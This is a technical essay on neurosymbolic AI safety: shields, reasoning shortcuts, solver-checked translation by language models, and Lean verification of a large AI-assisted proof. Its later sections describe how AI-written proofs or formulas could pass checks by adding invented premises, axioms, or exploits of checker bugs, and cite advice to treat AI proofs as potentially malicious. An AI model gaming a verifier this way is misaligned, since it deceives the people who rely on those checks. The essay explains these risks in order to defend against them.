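A shield built on worst-case assumptions can be needlessly restrictive. If the designers don't know whether the road is wet, they might assume that the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance is then 80 m, and the shield requires 100 m of free road instead of 60, even on a dry day. The proof of minimal interference doesn't rule this out, because it holds only relative to the model. With a sensor for wet roads, the shield can apply the stricter limit only when the road is wet. A risk threshold also permits more actions, but it weakens the guarantee.

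Overly strict rules are easy to miss unless someone counts the correct calls they block. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the correct solution. All 161 calls blocked by the cancellation gate were real violations, but 40 of the 42 blocked by a baggage gate were calls the agent should have made. Removing the baggage gate raised the success rate by 3 percentage points. They recommend auditing each rule separately for each model.

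### The cost of looking further ahead

The winning region accounts for the entire future, but computing it requires a model small enough to search. Pranger and Könighofer's tool examines states one by one, which limits it to small environments. Like Alshiekh and colleagues, they address this by leaving everything irrelevant to safety out of the model. The amount of computation then depends on this abstract model, however complicated the real environment is.

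A probabilistic logic shield normally checks only the next step. Yang and colleagues measured the cost of checking more in a game with moving ghosts:

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | 116 | 1,073 | 8,246 | 373,676 |
| Evaluation time | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 0.66 s | 27.39 s |
| Violations, normalised | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | not measured |

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this growth by judging whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. Because small risks accumulate, a manoeuvre can be dangerous even if every step passes a one-step check. A neural network learns to predict the product of the steps' safety probabilities. After each step, training moves its estimate towards

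safety of this step × estimated safety of the remaining steps

They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town. On a map of 43 × 43 cells, the safe route was a long detour around a military zone and a school. Agents with one-step shields never learned to reach the goal, but agents with manoeuvre-level shields did. The latter also committed 87% fewer violations than unshielded agents that chose among the same manoeuvres, and close to none when the safety network was trained beforehand. On a smaller map, where the agent was forced to repeat its previous move 30% of the time, both kinds of shielded agent reached the goal. The manoeuvre-level shield reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step shield, or by 98% when the safety network was trained beforehand.

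These experiments assumed correct rules and error-free sensors. The logic program defines which single steps are unsafe, and training cannot change it. But a trained network estimates whether a whole manoeuvre obeys the program, so the shield can allow an unsafe manoeuvre if it is unlike those in training.

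## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

Shields, output layers and fixed logic programs enforce rules on the symbols a network reports. A rule that a car must stop for pedestrians therefore works only if the network reports "pedestrian" when there is one. Training on final decisions often fails to ensure this, because a network can reach the right decisions with the wrong symbols. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) gave the first in-depth analysis of these reasoning shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

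### A swap that never causes a wrong stop

Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its network always mistakes one for the other. The table shows the result of applying the car's rule to the network's reports, and then the rule for an ambulance on an emergency call, which must stop only for pedestrians.

| What is there | What the network reports | Car | Ambulance |
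|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | drives on | drives on |
| Red light | Pedestrian | stops | stops needlessly |
| Pedestrian | Red light | stops | drives on |
| Both | Both | stops | stops |

The car's decision is right in every row, so even training data that cover every situation cannot reveal the swap. If the network is used only in this car, the car drives as well as it would with correct symbols. The system's explanations are still wrong, because it attributes a stop for a pedestrian to a red light.

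Marconato and colleagues define a shortcut as a set of symbol probabilities that fits the training answers as well as any network could, but differs from the true symbols. A shortcut is therefore an optimum of training. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) concludes that standard gradient-based training has no mechanism for escaping one. Its example is a network that reads every pair of digits that sums to 10 as 8 and 2.

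### Counting shortcuts before training

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview they revised in August 2026, express the definition in terms of two functions. Let g be a combination of true symbols, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rules, which turn symbols into an answer. The mapping α is a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

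and α(g) differs from g for at least one combination. This assumes that the image settles which symbols are true, and that the symbols settle the answer.

In the car example, one combination leads to driving on and three lead to stopping. The network has to report "nothing" correctly. It can report each of the other three combinations as any of the three, so the number of mappings that fit is

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

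One of them is the intended mapping, which leaves 26 shortcuts. If the training images never show a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can report that combination in any of four ways. The count then rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 mappings, 35 of which are shortcuts.

For the three digit images from the first section, a mapping fits if

α(first) + α(second) = α(third)

Reporting 0 for everything meets this condition on every image. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* distinguishes such trivial solutions from shortcuts like the swap, in which the symbols carry information under the wrong names.

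The structure of the network also affects the number of shortcuts. Suppose the input is two images of bits, and the rule is that the answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. A network that reads both images together has 2² × 2² = 16 mappings that fit the rule, 15 of them shortcuts. If one network reads each image separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. That network has no shortcuts if the answer is the sum of the bits instead.

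The overview reports a general test for separate reading, which Wang and colleagues proved in 2023. A rule passes if, when it is given k copies of the same symbol, each symbol leads to a different answer. Digit addition passes because the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on through 9 + 9 are all different. For rules that pass, the error rate on symbols falls to zero along with the error rate on answers, but it may fall only as fast as the k-th root of the answer error rate. With two digits, a 1% error rate on sums is compatible with an error rate on the order of 10% on digits. The result assumes that all combinations of digits can appear in training.

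Realistic problems have far too many mappings to check one by one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, which includes a counting tool called countrss. The tool writes the condition as a logical formula and passes it to a program that counts solutions. In one test, the label was whether three bits contained an odd number of ones. Of the mappings the tool covers, 24 fitted when the training data included every combination of bits, and 192 fitted when it included only one example.

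*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" in the car's rule doesn't change its result. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, the method behind that analysis checks whether any shortcut exists, while countrss estimates how many there are.

Developers can do these calculations before they choose an architecture. Probabilistic and fuzzy logic systems agree with ordinary logic whenever the symbols are certain, so a mapping that always outputs definite symbols is a shortcut for all of these systems or for none of them.

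### Right answers from wrong symbols

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks and semantic loss on data that covered every combination. For each system they collected 30 networks that gave nearly perfect answers. On the three-bit task, all of these networks had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, where the network read both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, all the logic tensor networks and 82.9% of the semantic loss networks had learned one. When the network had to read each input separately, none learned a shortcut on either task. The addition experiments in earlier sections mostly avoided shortcuts by having the network read each image separately.

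Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data lacked most combinations. A further test trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column adds two remedies to the concept labels (human labels for the symbols): a reconstruction penalty, explained below, and an entropy term that rewards spreading predictions over all digits.

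| | Sums | Digits | Digits, with concept labels | Digits, with labels and both other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 96.2 |
| Logic tensor network | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.5 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 47.2 |

Guessing would give a digit score of about 10, so scores near 0 show that the networks had systematically replaced digits with others that give the same sums. The system with semantic loss was the hardest to correct, probably because a separate neural layer produces its answers and can compensate for wrong digits.

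The same gap appears on real driving data. BDD-OIA is a collection of dashcam images labeled with 21 true-or-false symbols and four actions, such as stopping or turning left. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the symbols. For some actions, the network output the same combination of symbols in every situation that permits the action.

Bortolotti and colleagues built a synthetic version of this task so that they could also change the rules. They tested the ambulance case, along with other kinds of network:

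| | Actions | Symbols | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic tensor network | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and computes its answer from them alone, usually with a simple learned layer. It was the only system here that had concept labels, for about 700 examples. CLIP is a model pretrained on images and their captions.

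Every system did worse under the ambulance rules. The two neurosymbolic systems lost 18 and 10 points, much less than the plain network, but still scored well below what a correct rule with correct symbols would achieve. The network using CLIP lost only 9 points despite having the lowest symbol score. It has no explicit symbols, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract them from its internal activity with a method that can add noise, and the score may therefore understate the quality of its representation.

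### Labels and additional tasks

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the car example, suppose people label every image for red lights but not for pedestrians. Four of the 27 mappings still fit. The network has to report a lone pedestrian correctly, since that is the only remaining reason to stop. But when a red light and a pedestrian appear together, it can still report only the red light, and the ambulance would drive on. Labelling both symbols in all four combinations leaves only the intended mapping.

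On the real driving data, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Even with the labels, many symbols were still wrong. For left turns, the labels were poor, and many images lacked labels for concepts that were present.

In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of symbols, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. With 21 true-or-false symbols there are about two million combinations, although many of them cannot occur. One variant needs fewer labels. The network is given a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes, and classifies new inputs by their similarity to these. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues list this method as successful on digits and on pictures of simple shapes but not on BDD-OIA. The method depends on concepts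 forming distinct clusters, which they may not do in street scenes.

Another remedy is to train the same network on several tasks. If it has to produce the right decisions for the ambulance as well as the car, four mappings fit:

- It has to report "nothing" and a lone red light correctly.
- It can report a lone pedestrian as a pedestrian with or without a red light.
- It can report a red light with a pedestrian in the same two ways.

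Three shortcuts remain, but none affects either vehicle, because the network never misses a pedestrian.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this idea with digits. All three systems scored 0.0 on digits when trained only on sums, 37.6 to 78.1 when trained only on products, and at least 98.3 when trained on both. No other single remedy they tested did as well on incomplete data.

The second task has to separate the right symbols, though. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues consider a network that sees only two pairs of images, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and has to give both the sum and the product of each pair. Four readings fit these examples, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues state that only the correct reading fits, but further pairs would be needed to exclude the other three. Designing a natural set of tasks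 that removes all shortcuts is still an open problem.

Designers can also add rules that break a symmetry. For example, a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once helps distinguish red lights from pedestrians, if the data include pedestrians at green lights. Designers cannot do this for digit addition, because any change would make the rule something other than addition.

### Redrawing the input

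A reconstruction penalty requires no labels. A second network redraws the image from the reported symbols and some information about style, such as handwriting, and training penalises differences from the original. Images with different true symbols then need different reports, because the second network could not redraw both correctly from the same symbols.

In the car example, this excludes every mapping that reports two situations the same way. Six mappings remain, one for each way of permuting the three situations that lead to a stop. Five of them are shortcuts, including the swap, because the second network can learn that a reported red light means a pedestrian and still redraw the image easily.

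The digit experiments support this. With reconstruction alone, all three digit scores stayed at 0.1 or below, and the sum scores fell from 85.1 to 79.8 for DeepProbLog and from 98.1 to 76.3 for logic tensor networks. Adding reconstruction to concept labels and the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's digit score from 88.0 to 96.2 but made no difference for logic tensor networks, which had already reached 98.6. Reconstructing a street scene is also much harder than reconstructing a digit, because the network has to separate each pedestrian from the background.

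### Networks that disagree about the symbols

If the data do not determine what a symbol means, a network's output can at least reflect that uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving equal probability to all the combinations that the data do not distinguish.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) addresses this by training several networks with a loss that favors different solutions. One network might report every hazard as a red light and another might report every hazard as a pedestrian. Both stop the car when shown a pedestrian. Averaging their reports gives each symbol a probability of 0.5, which warns users that the system cannot tell the two apart. The networks agree about green lights, so confidence in that symbol stays high.

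Averaging whole networks also avoids the limit that the independence assumption places on a single network. The overview reports that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets similar or better results from a single network that generates the symbols jointly by diffusion.

These methods don't remove any shortcuts, and they take more computation than a single ordinary network. They are useful because people can act on the uncertainty. An ambulance could stop whenever the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5, though it would then also stop at many red lights. Developers can also ask people to label only the most uncertain symbols, which in experiments took fewer labels than earlier ways of choosing what to label.

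### Learned rules and pretrained concepts

A concept bottleneck model also learns the rule that takes it from concepts to answers, so the rule can be wrong too. The overview calls it a joint reasoning shortcut when the model gets the right answers with wrong concepts, a wrong rule or both. Suppose a model has to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. It can read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which are all correct. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1.

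With enough concept labels, such a model can recognise the concepts well but still learn the wrong rule. Many remedies for ordinary shortcuts, including training on several tasks, help less here.

Pretrained models are a cheaper source of labels. In their overview, Marra and colleagues describe label-free concept bottleneck models, which use language and vision-language models to connect parts of a network with named concepts. The connection can reproduce the pretrained model's mistakes. They cite two studies from 2025 in which vision-language models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts, despite having to distinguish colours and shapes to match images to captions. They also cite work on language models that write both the concepts and a program for a task, and sometimes reach high accuracy with symbols that correspond to nothing in the input. These results predate the strongest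 models of late 2026, which may well provide better labels.

No remedy so far works in every case. As of the August 2026 revision, Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open problem to find an effective method that doesn't require substantial labelling.

### What a name contributes

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers who call a part of their program UNDERSTAND and then treat the name as evidence that the program understands. He recommended a neutral name such as G0034, so that researchers would have to show what the part does.

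John Wentworth's forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) applies a similar argument to models with explicit variables. A diagram in which "rain" and "sprinkler" lead to "wet pavement" seems easy to understand largely because of its labels. The mathematics would be the same whatever the variables were called.

The stop rule passes no better than the diagram. With neutral names it becomes

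if X1 or X2, then stop

A solver treats this rule exactly like the original. The rule doesn't connect X1 with red lights or even distinguish X1 from X2, and the count of 26 shortcuts measures how much of the meaning came from the names.

In the forum thread *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one participant concludes that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. That conclusion goes further than the argument about names. Rules can still determine a game's legal moves or block a forbidden database change when the symbols come from the program's own records, because no network has to recognise anything.

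Where a network does supply the symbols, the best reply is that people can inspect and correct them. Marra and colleagues point out that every answer must pass through the explicit symbols, so a user can trace which ones led to it, correct a wrong one and use the correction for further training. The trace accurately describes the symbolic calculation but not how the network arrived at its symbols. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the trace "red light, therefore stop" will look correct until someone compares it with the image.

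Some faults are easier to repair than others. If a network has consistently swapped two symbols, people can fix the fault by exchanging their names. If it labels both hazards as red lights, renaming cannot recover the difference, and the network needs further training. Such retraining can work, as it did for NS-VQA, the picture-answering system whose developers retrained only its shape recogniser.

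Wagner and Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, want to extend inspection to networks that have no explicit symbols. Their method connects patterns inside a trained network with logical predicates, so that users can ask how the patterns relate and then impose corrections as constraints in further training. They expect this to reduce shortcuts, but the applications they present concern image recognition and fairness. The corrections are soft constraints because they enter through the loss of a logic tensor network, so users have to check after training whether the network satisfies them.

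## What does a solver or proof checker guarantee when a language model writes its input?

A language model can translate a written question into formulas that state facts and rules, and a solver can compute the answer from them exactly. The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas match the text. Because people can read the formulas, the model's translation mistakes are easier to find than mistakes inside a network.

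Logic-LM and LINC established this design in 2023. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) describes how later systems added loops that repair faulty translations. But once the model produced a formal problem that ran, these systems accepted the result without checking whether the source text supported the premises.

### A valid derivation from an invented premise

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days to customers who have a receipt. As a rule:

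if returnedInTime(x) and hasReceipt(x), then refund(x)

A customer writes that she wants to return a lamp she bought three weeks ago. The model translates her message into two facts, returnedInTime(lamp) and hasReceipt(lamp), and the solver applies the refund rule to derive refund(lamp). The derivation is valid, but the customer never mentioned a receipt. The model could also write refund(lamp) as a fact, and the solver would then return it without using the rule.

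The solver cannot detect either mistake because it works only with the formulas. A person or another program has to check the formulas against the message.

### How CPUNeSy controls what the model writes

CPUNeSy adds that comparison. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the source text and proposes facts and if-then rules.
2. A gate checks each proposal against the source. It rejects unsupported proposals and stores the evidence for the others.
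3. The gate also rejects any proposed fact whose predicate appears in the conclusion of a rule. In the shop example, the model may propose hasReceipt(lamp) but not refund(lamp).
4. The model translates each question twice, and the system declines to answer if the two passes disagree.
5. An exact program derives the answer, and a verifier checks every step of the derivation before the system releases it.

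The third step guarantees that any derivation of a refund uses the refund rule, whatever the model proposes. Only the check against the source can catch the invented receipt.

Li and colleagues prove a broader guarantee, assuming that the source checker accepts only what the source supports and the verifier accepts only valid steps. Every stored premise then has a record of its support that people can recheck, and every answer follows from the stored premises within a limited number of steps. Deleting a premise also deletes every stored conclusion that depends on it.

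The assumption about the source checker is the weak one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established it for ordinary text. For questions about contracts, the source checker is a language model, which may misread a clause in the same way as the translator. For medical calculations, the gate checks types and units. If a patient's notes give a weight of 60 kg and the model writes 80 kg, the gate accepts 80 kg because its type and units are correct.

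### Most of the gain comes from the solver

Li and colleagues tested CPUNeSy on five sets of questions: two on law, one on medical calculations, and two on chains of results in libraries of formal mathematics. On multi-step questions in law and mathematics, it scored up to 35 percentage points higher than language models that reasoned step by step or retrieved relevant text. Every declined question counted as an error.

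One of the legal sets has 240 questions that take two to four steps. In some of them, a link in the middle of the chain is missing, so the conclusion no longer follows. The table shows how often each system was right:

| | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, step-by-step reasoning | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Language model with retrieved text | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Logic-LM | 83.3% | 68.3% |
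| Solver, one translation, no gate | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| CPUNeSy | 97.1% | 98.3% |

The solver without a gate did at least as well as the full system, so the gate does not explain the gain. Li and colleagues examined twelve wrong answers from the competing systems, and each skipped exactly one link. Logic-LM also uses a solver but did no better than a language model alone, so how the model writes the solver's input seems to matter too.

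The full system answered 233 of the 240 questions, all correctly. Compared with the ungated solver, it gave two fewer wrong answers but left six more questions unanswered and used 145,422 more tokens. By Li and colleagues' cost formula, it is therefore worth using only if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as an unanswered question, even before counting the extra tokens.

In these runs, the ban on certain predicates was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues later tested an actual barrier by inserting forbidden conclusions into recorded model outputs. The barrier left all the recorded answers unchanged.

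One experiment isolated the effect of the source check by applying it to a fixed set of translations of contract questions. With DeepSeek as the translator, the two passes had agreed on 252 wrong answers. The check withheld 63 of them, a quarter, along with 51 correct answers. With Seed as the translator, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones.

The next table shows the trade-off on public test sets. The last column gives the same language model's result with step-by-step reasoning or with retrieved text, whichever is better.

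| | Answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Language model without a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, Seed | 93.0% | 87.6% | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | 79.9% | 88.7% | 70.9% | 79.9% |
| Medical, Seed | 78.0% | 92.9% | 72.5% | 76.2% |
| Medical, DeepSeek | 66.6% | 95.2% | 63.5% | 85.5% |
| Mathematics, Seed | 98.5% | 93.9% | 92.5% | 51.0% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek | 89.5% | 88.3% | 79.0% | 51.5% |

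The language models scored close to chance on the mathematics questions. CPUNeSy could follow the recorded links between results, so its score measures lookup and derivation rather than the ability to find proofs.

On the medical questions, CPUNeSy declined to answer so often that it got fewer right overall than the language model with retrieved text. When it passed the declined questions to that model, the total answered correctly rose to 90.1% for Seed and 90.4% for DeepSeek. The guarantee doesn't cover the added answers, so a user would need to know whether it covers the one they received.

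### When both passes make the same mistake

Agreement between two passes is good evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each pass gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If the errors are independent, both passes are wrong on 1% of questions, and the system declines to answer the 18% on which they disagree. If the errors always coincide, both are wrong on 10%, and the system never declines to answer.

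More passes do not solve this. Li and colleagues prove that the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of questions on which the model tends to make the same mistake each time. Their results on legal questions fit this pattern. CPUNeSy did better than the language model alone when K3 or K2.6 did the translating, and no better or worse with GLM. It scored 7.9 points lower than the language model alone with DeepSeek and with Qwen2.5-72B, which both tended to repeat their errors.

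### How faithful are the translations?

When the solver is exact, wrong answers indirectly measure translation errors. Among the questions it answered, CPUNeSy was wrong on 11% to 12% of the contract questions and 5% to 7% of the medical ones. The derivations were exact, so most of these errors presumably came from what the models extracted from the text.

Li and colleagues also reran the two systems from 2023 on the contract questions. Logic-LM scored 0% with both models, and LINC scored 16.0% with Seed and 0.2% with DeepSeek. Scores this low suggest that the translations rarely produced a usable answer. On the medical questions, the same systems scored between 44.7% and 77.5%, so the fidelity of the translations depends heavily on the kind of text and the format of the formulas.

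*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* directly measures how well a language model translates rules into formulas. It counts the combinations of outputs that the model's formula allows and compares them with those allowed by an expert's formula. The model's formula is permissive if it allows all of the expert's combinations and others too, and strict if it allows only some of them. If it forbids some of the expert's combinations and also allows others that the expert's formula forbids, the two formulas are incomparable.

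The paper's own example shows how easily the meaning can shift. A sentence that lets a car move forward when the light is green and the road is clear becomes

if green and clear, then forward

This formula obliges the car to move whenever the light is green and the road is clear. It also allows the car to drive on when the light is not green. A reader could just as well take the sentence to mean

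if forward, then green and clear

Four of the eight possible combinations satisfy both formulas. Three satisfy only the first, and in these the car drives although the light is not green or the road is not clear. One satisfies only the second, and in it the car stands still at a green light with a clear road. If the author meant the second formula, the first has a precision of 4/7 ≈ 0.57 and a recall of 4/5 = 0.80.

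These errors matter most when an output layer enforces the formula, because the layer can never produce a correct answer that a too-strict formula excludes.

In the paper, capable models often wrote formulas similar to those of human experts, though this depended on how detailed the description was. Errors in a syntactically valid formula often had little effect on the accuracy of the final predictions. That is less reassuring for a safety rule, since a mistake about a rare situation may hardly affect average accuracy. The test was also easier than a typical application, because the models received a complete list of variables with their meanings.

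### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that uses logic to check chatbots' answers. A customer first creates a policy, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes as a set of formal rules with a schema of variables. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into logic. The translation contains premises, claims and a confidence score from 0 to 1, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*. The service then checks the claims against the premises and the rules.

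If a chatbot promised a refund for the lamp, the claim would be refund(lamp) and the premise would be returnedInTime(lamp). The correct verdict would be "satisfiable", which AWS explains as an answer that could be true or false depending on further assumptions. Here, it depends on whether there is a receipt. If the translation wrongly added the receipt, the verdict would be "valid". AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* also lists the verdicts "invalid" and "impossible". "Impossible" means that contradictions prevent any valid conclusion.

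Customers can test the rules and the translations separately before saving what AWS calls an immutable version of the policy. Training therefore cannot change the rules. But the service only reports its verdict, so enforcement depends on how the customer's application uses it. Whether the logic matches the meaning of the original text depends on the translation, and the confidence score is only the system's own estimate of the translation's accuracy.

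AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the company's own figure and an upper limit, and it does not measure how many wrong responses pass. The announcement also promises "provable assurance", but a proof can only cover the reasoning done after the text has been translated into logic. In ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*, outside experts cautioned that the tool would not prevent every hallucination.

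### Lean: an untrusted proof of a fixed statement

In mathematics, people can give the language model a safer role by fixing the statement themselves and having the model write only the proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. If the model invents a step, as it invented the receipt, the checker rejects the proof. The error then leaves the statement unproved instead of producing a wrong answer, like the translation error in the shop example.

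The most widely discussed system of this kind is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant created by Leonardo de Moura. Its elaborator expands a proof written with shortcuts into a complete derivation in Lean's basic logic. Its kernel, a much smaller program, then checks this derivation step by step. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the elaborator is untrusted by design. The design tolerates errors in the elaborator and in the model that wrote the proof, because the kernel has to reject any invalid derivation by itself.

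A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules exactly to every proof, however the model found it, whereas a neural theorem prover accepts a proof step if the symbols it matches are similar enough.

The kernel cannot tell whether the statement is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

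for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. Adding a condition that no numbers can meet would be a more dangerous mistake, because the statement would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

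### Training a network with a proof checker

A proof checker can also train the network that writes the proofs. Google DeepMind used Lean this way in AlphaProof, the main part of the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Nature* published the work in November 2025, as Lean records in its project history. The training loop has four steps:

1. A language model translates a large number of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean statements.
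2. A network proposes proof steps, and a tree search like AlphaGo's explores sequences of them to prove or disprove each statement.
3. Lean checks every step.
4. The network trains on the successful proofs and returns to the remaining problems.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of the problem and trained on those before trying the original again.

Translation errors do little harm in this training loop, because a proof of a mistranslated problem is still a correct example to learn from. At the Olympiad, the problem statements had to be accurate, so people translated them by hand. Training changes the network's weights but not the rules Lean uses to check its proofs.

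### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge presented the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Confidence in the proof therefore could not depend on anyone having read and understood all of it.

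A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met four criteria that Buzzard had published the week before.

The first criterion is that the statement is correct. Alpöge's proof uses Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year earlier. In words, the definition is:

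if zeta(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Here zeta is the Riemann zeta function, and s is any complex number. The negative even numbers are zeros that the hypothesis does not cover. An exception is needed at s = 1 because the function has no ordinary value there.

The code also has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Compiling proofs this long can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores.

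The third criterion is that the code proves the right statement, not a similar one hidden among millions of lines. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

Finally, the proof has to be valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They checked an export containing only the derivation, so no malicious code in the original files could interfere with them.

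*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) documents checks that Sutherland ran at MIT on a proof with 175,187 modules and an export of about 62 gigabytes. He confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, which rules out a proof that quietly alters a definition. The checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped find the proof, but he published the files and instructions so that others can repeat the checks without it.

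### Trust in the axioms and the kernel

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, much as a model could write refund(lamp) as a fact. Sutherland's audit found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal. Most mathematicians accept all three.

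The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of numbers. It exploited a missing check in the kernel. Another developer reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and de Moura's team published a fix one hour after the report.

The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker independent of Lean's kernel, because of an unrelated bug. The current version, which already had a fix for that bug, would have caught the error. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Extra checkers, like CPUNeSy's extra passes, add protection only to the extent that they don't share errors. A security AI from OpenAI later found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda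 caught them all.

As a precaution, the official Lean manual now advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious (Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*). Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

Breitner wrote con-leche in response to the bugs of 2026. His earlier checker justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but was too slow for practical use. con-leche instead comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. This also addresses the worry that Lean's logic, and not only its code, might have a flaw. Users still have to trust set theory and the computers that run the checker.

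### Trust in the statement

Lean's rules meet the three conditions for authority better than the rules in any system that has to interpret text or images. Lean's kernel checks every proof, and training cannot change the kernel. The symbols have formal definitions, so no network has to supply their meaning, but people still have to check that those definitions express what they intend.

For the Riemann hypothesis that was relatively easy, because the statement fits on one line and uses definitions that experts had already examined. Buzzard gives two harder cases. The Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The other case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which the company Axiom Math verified. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written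 by AI, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

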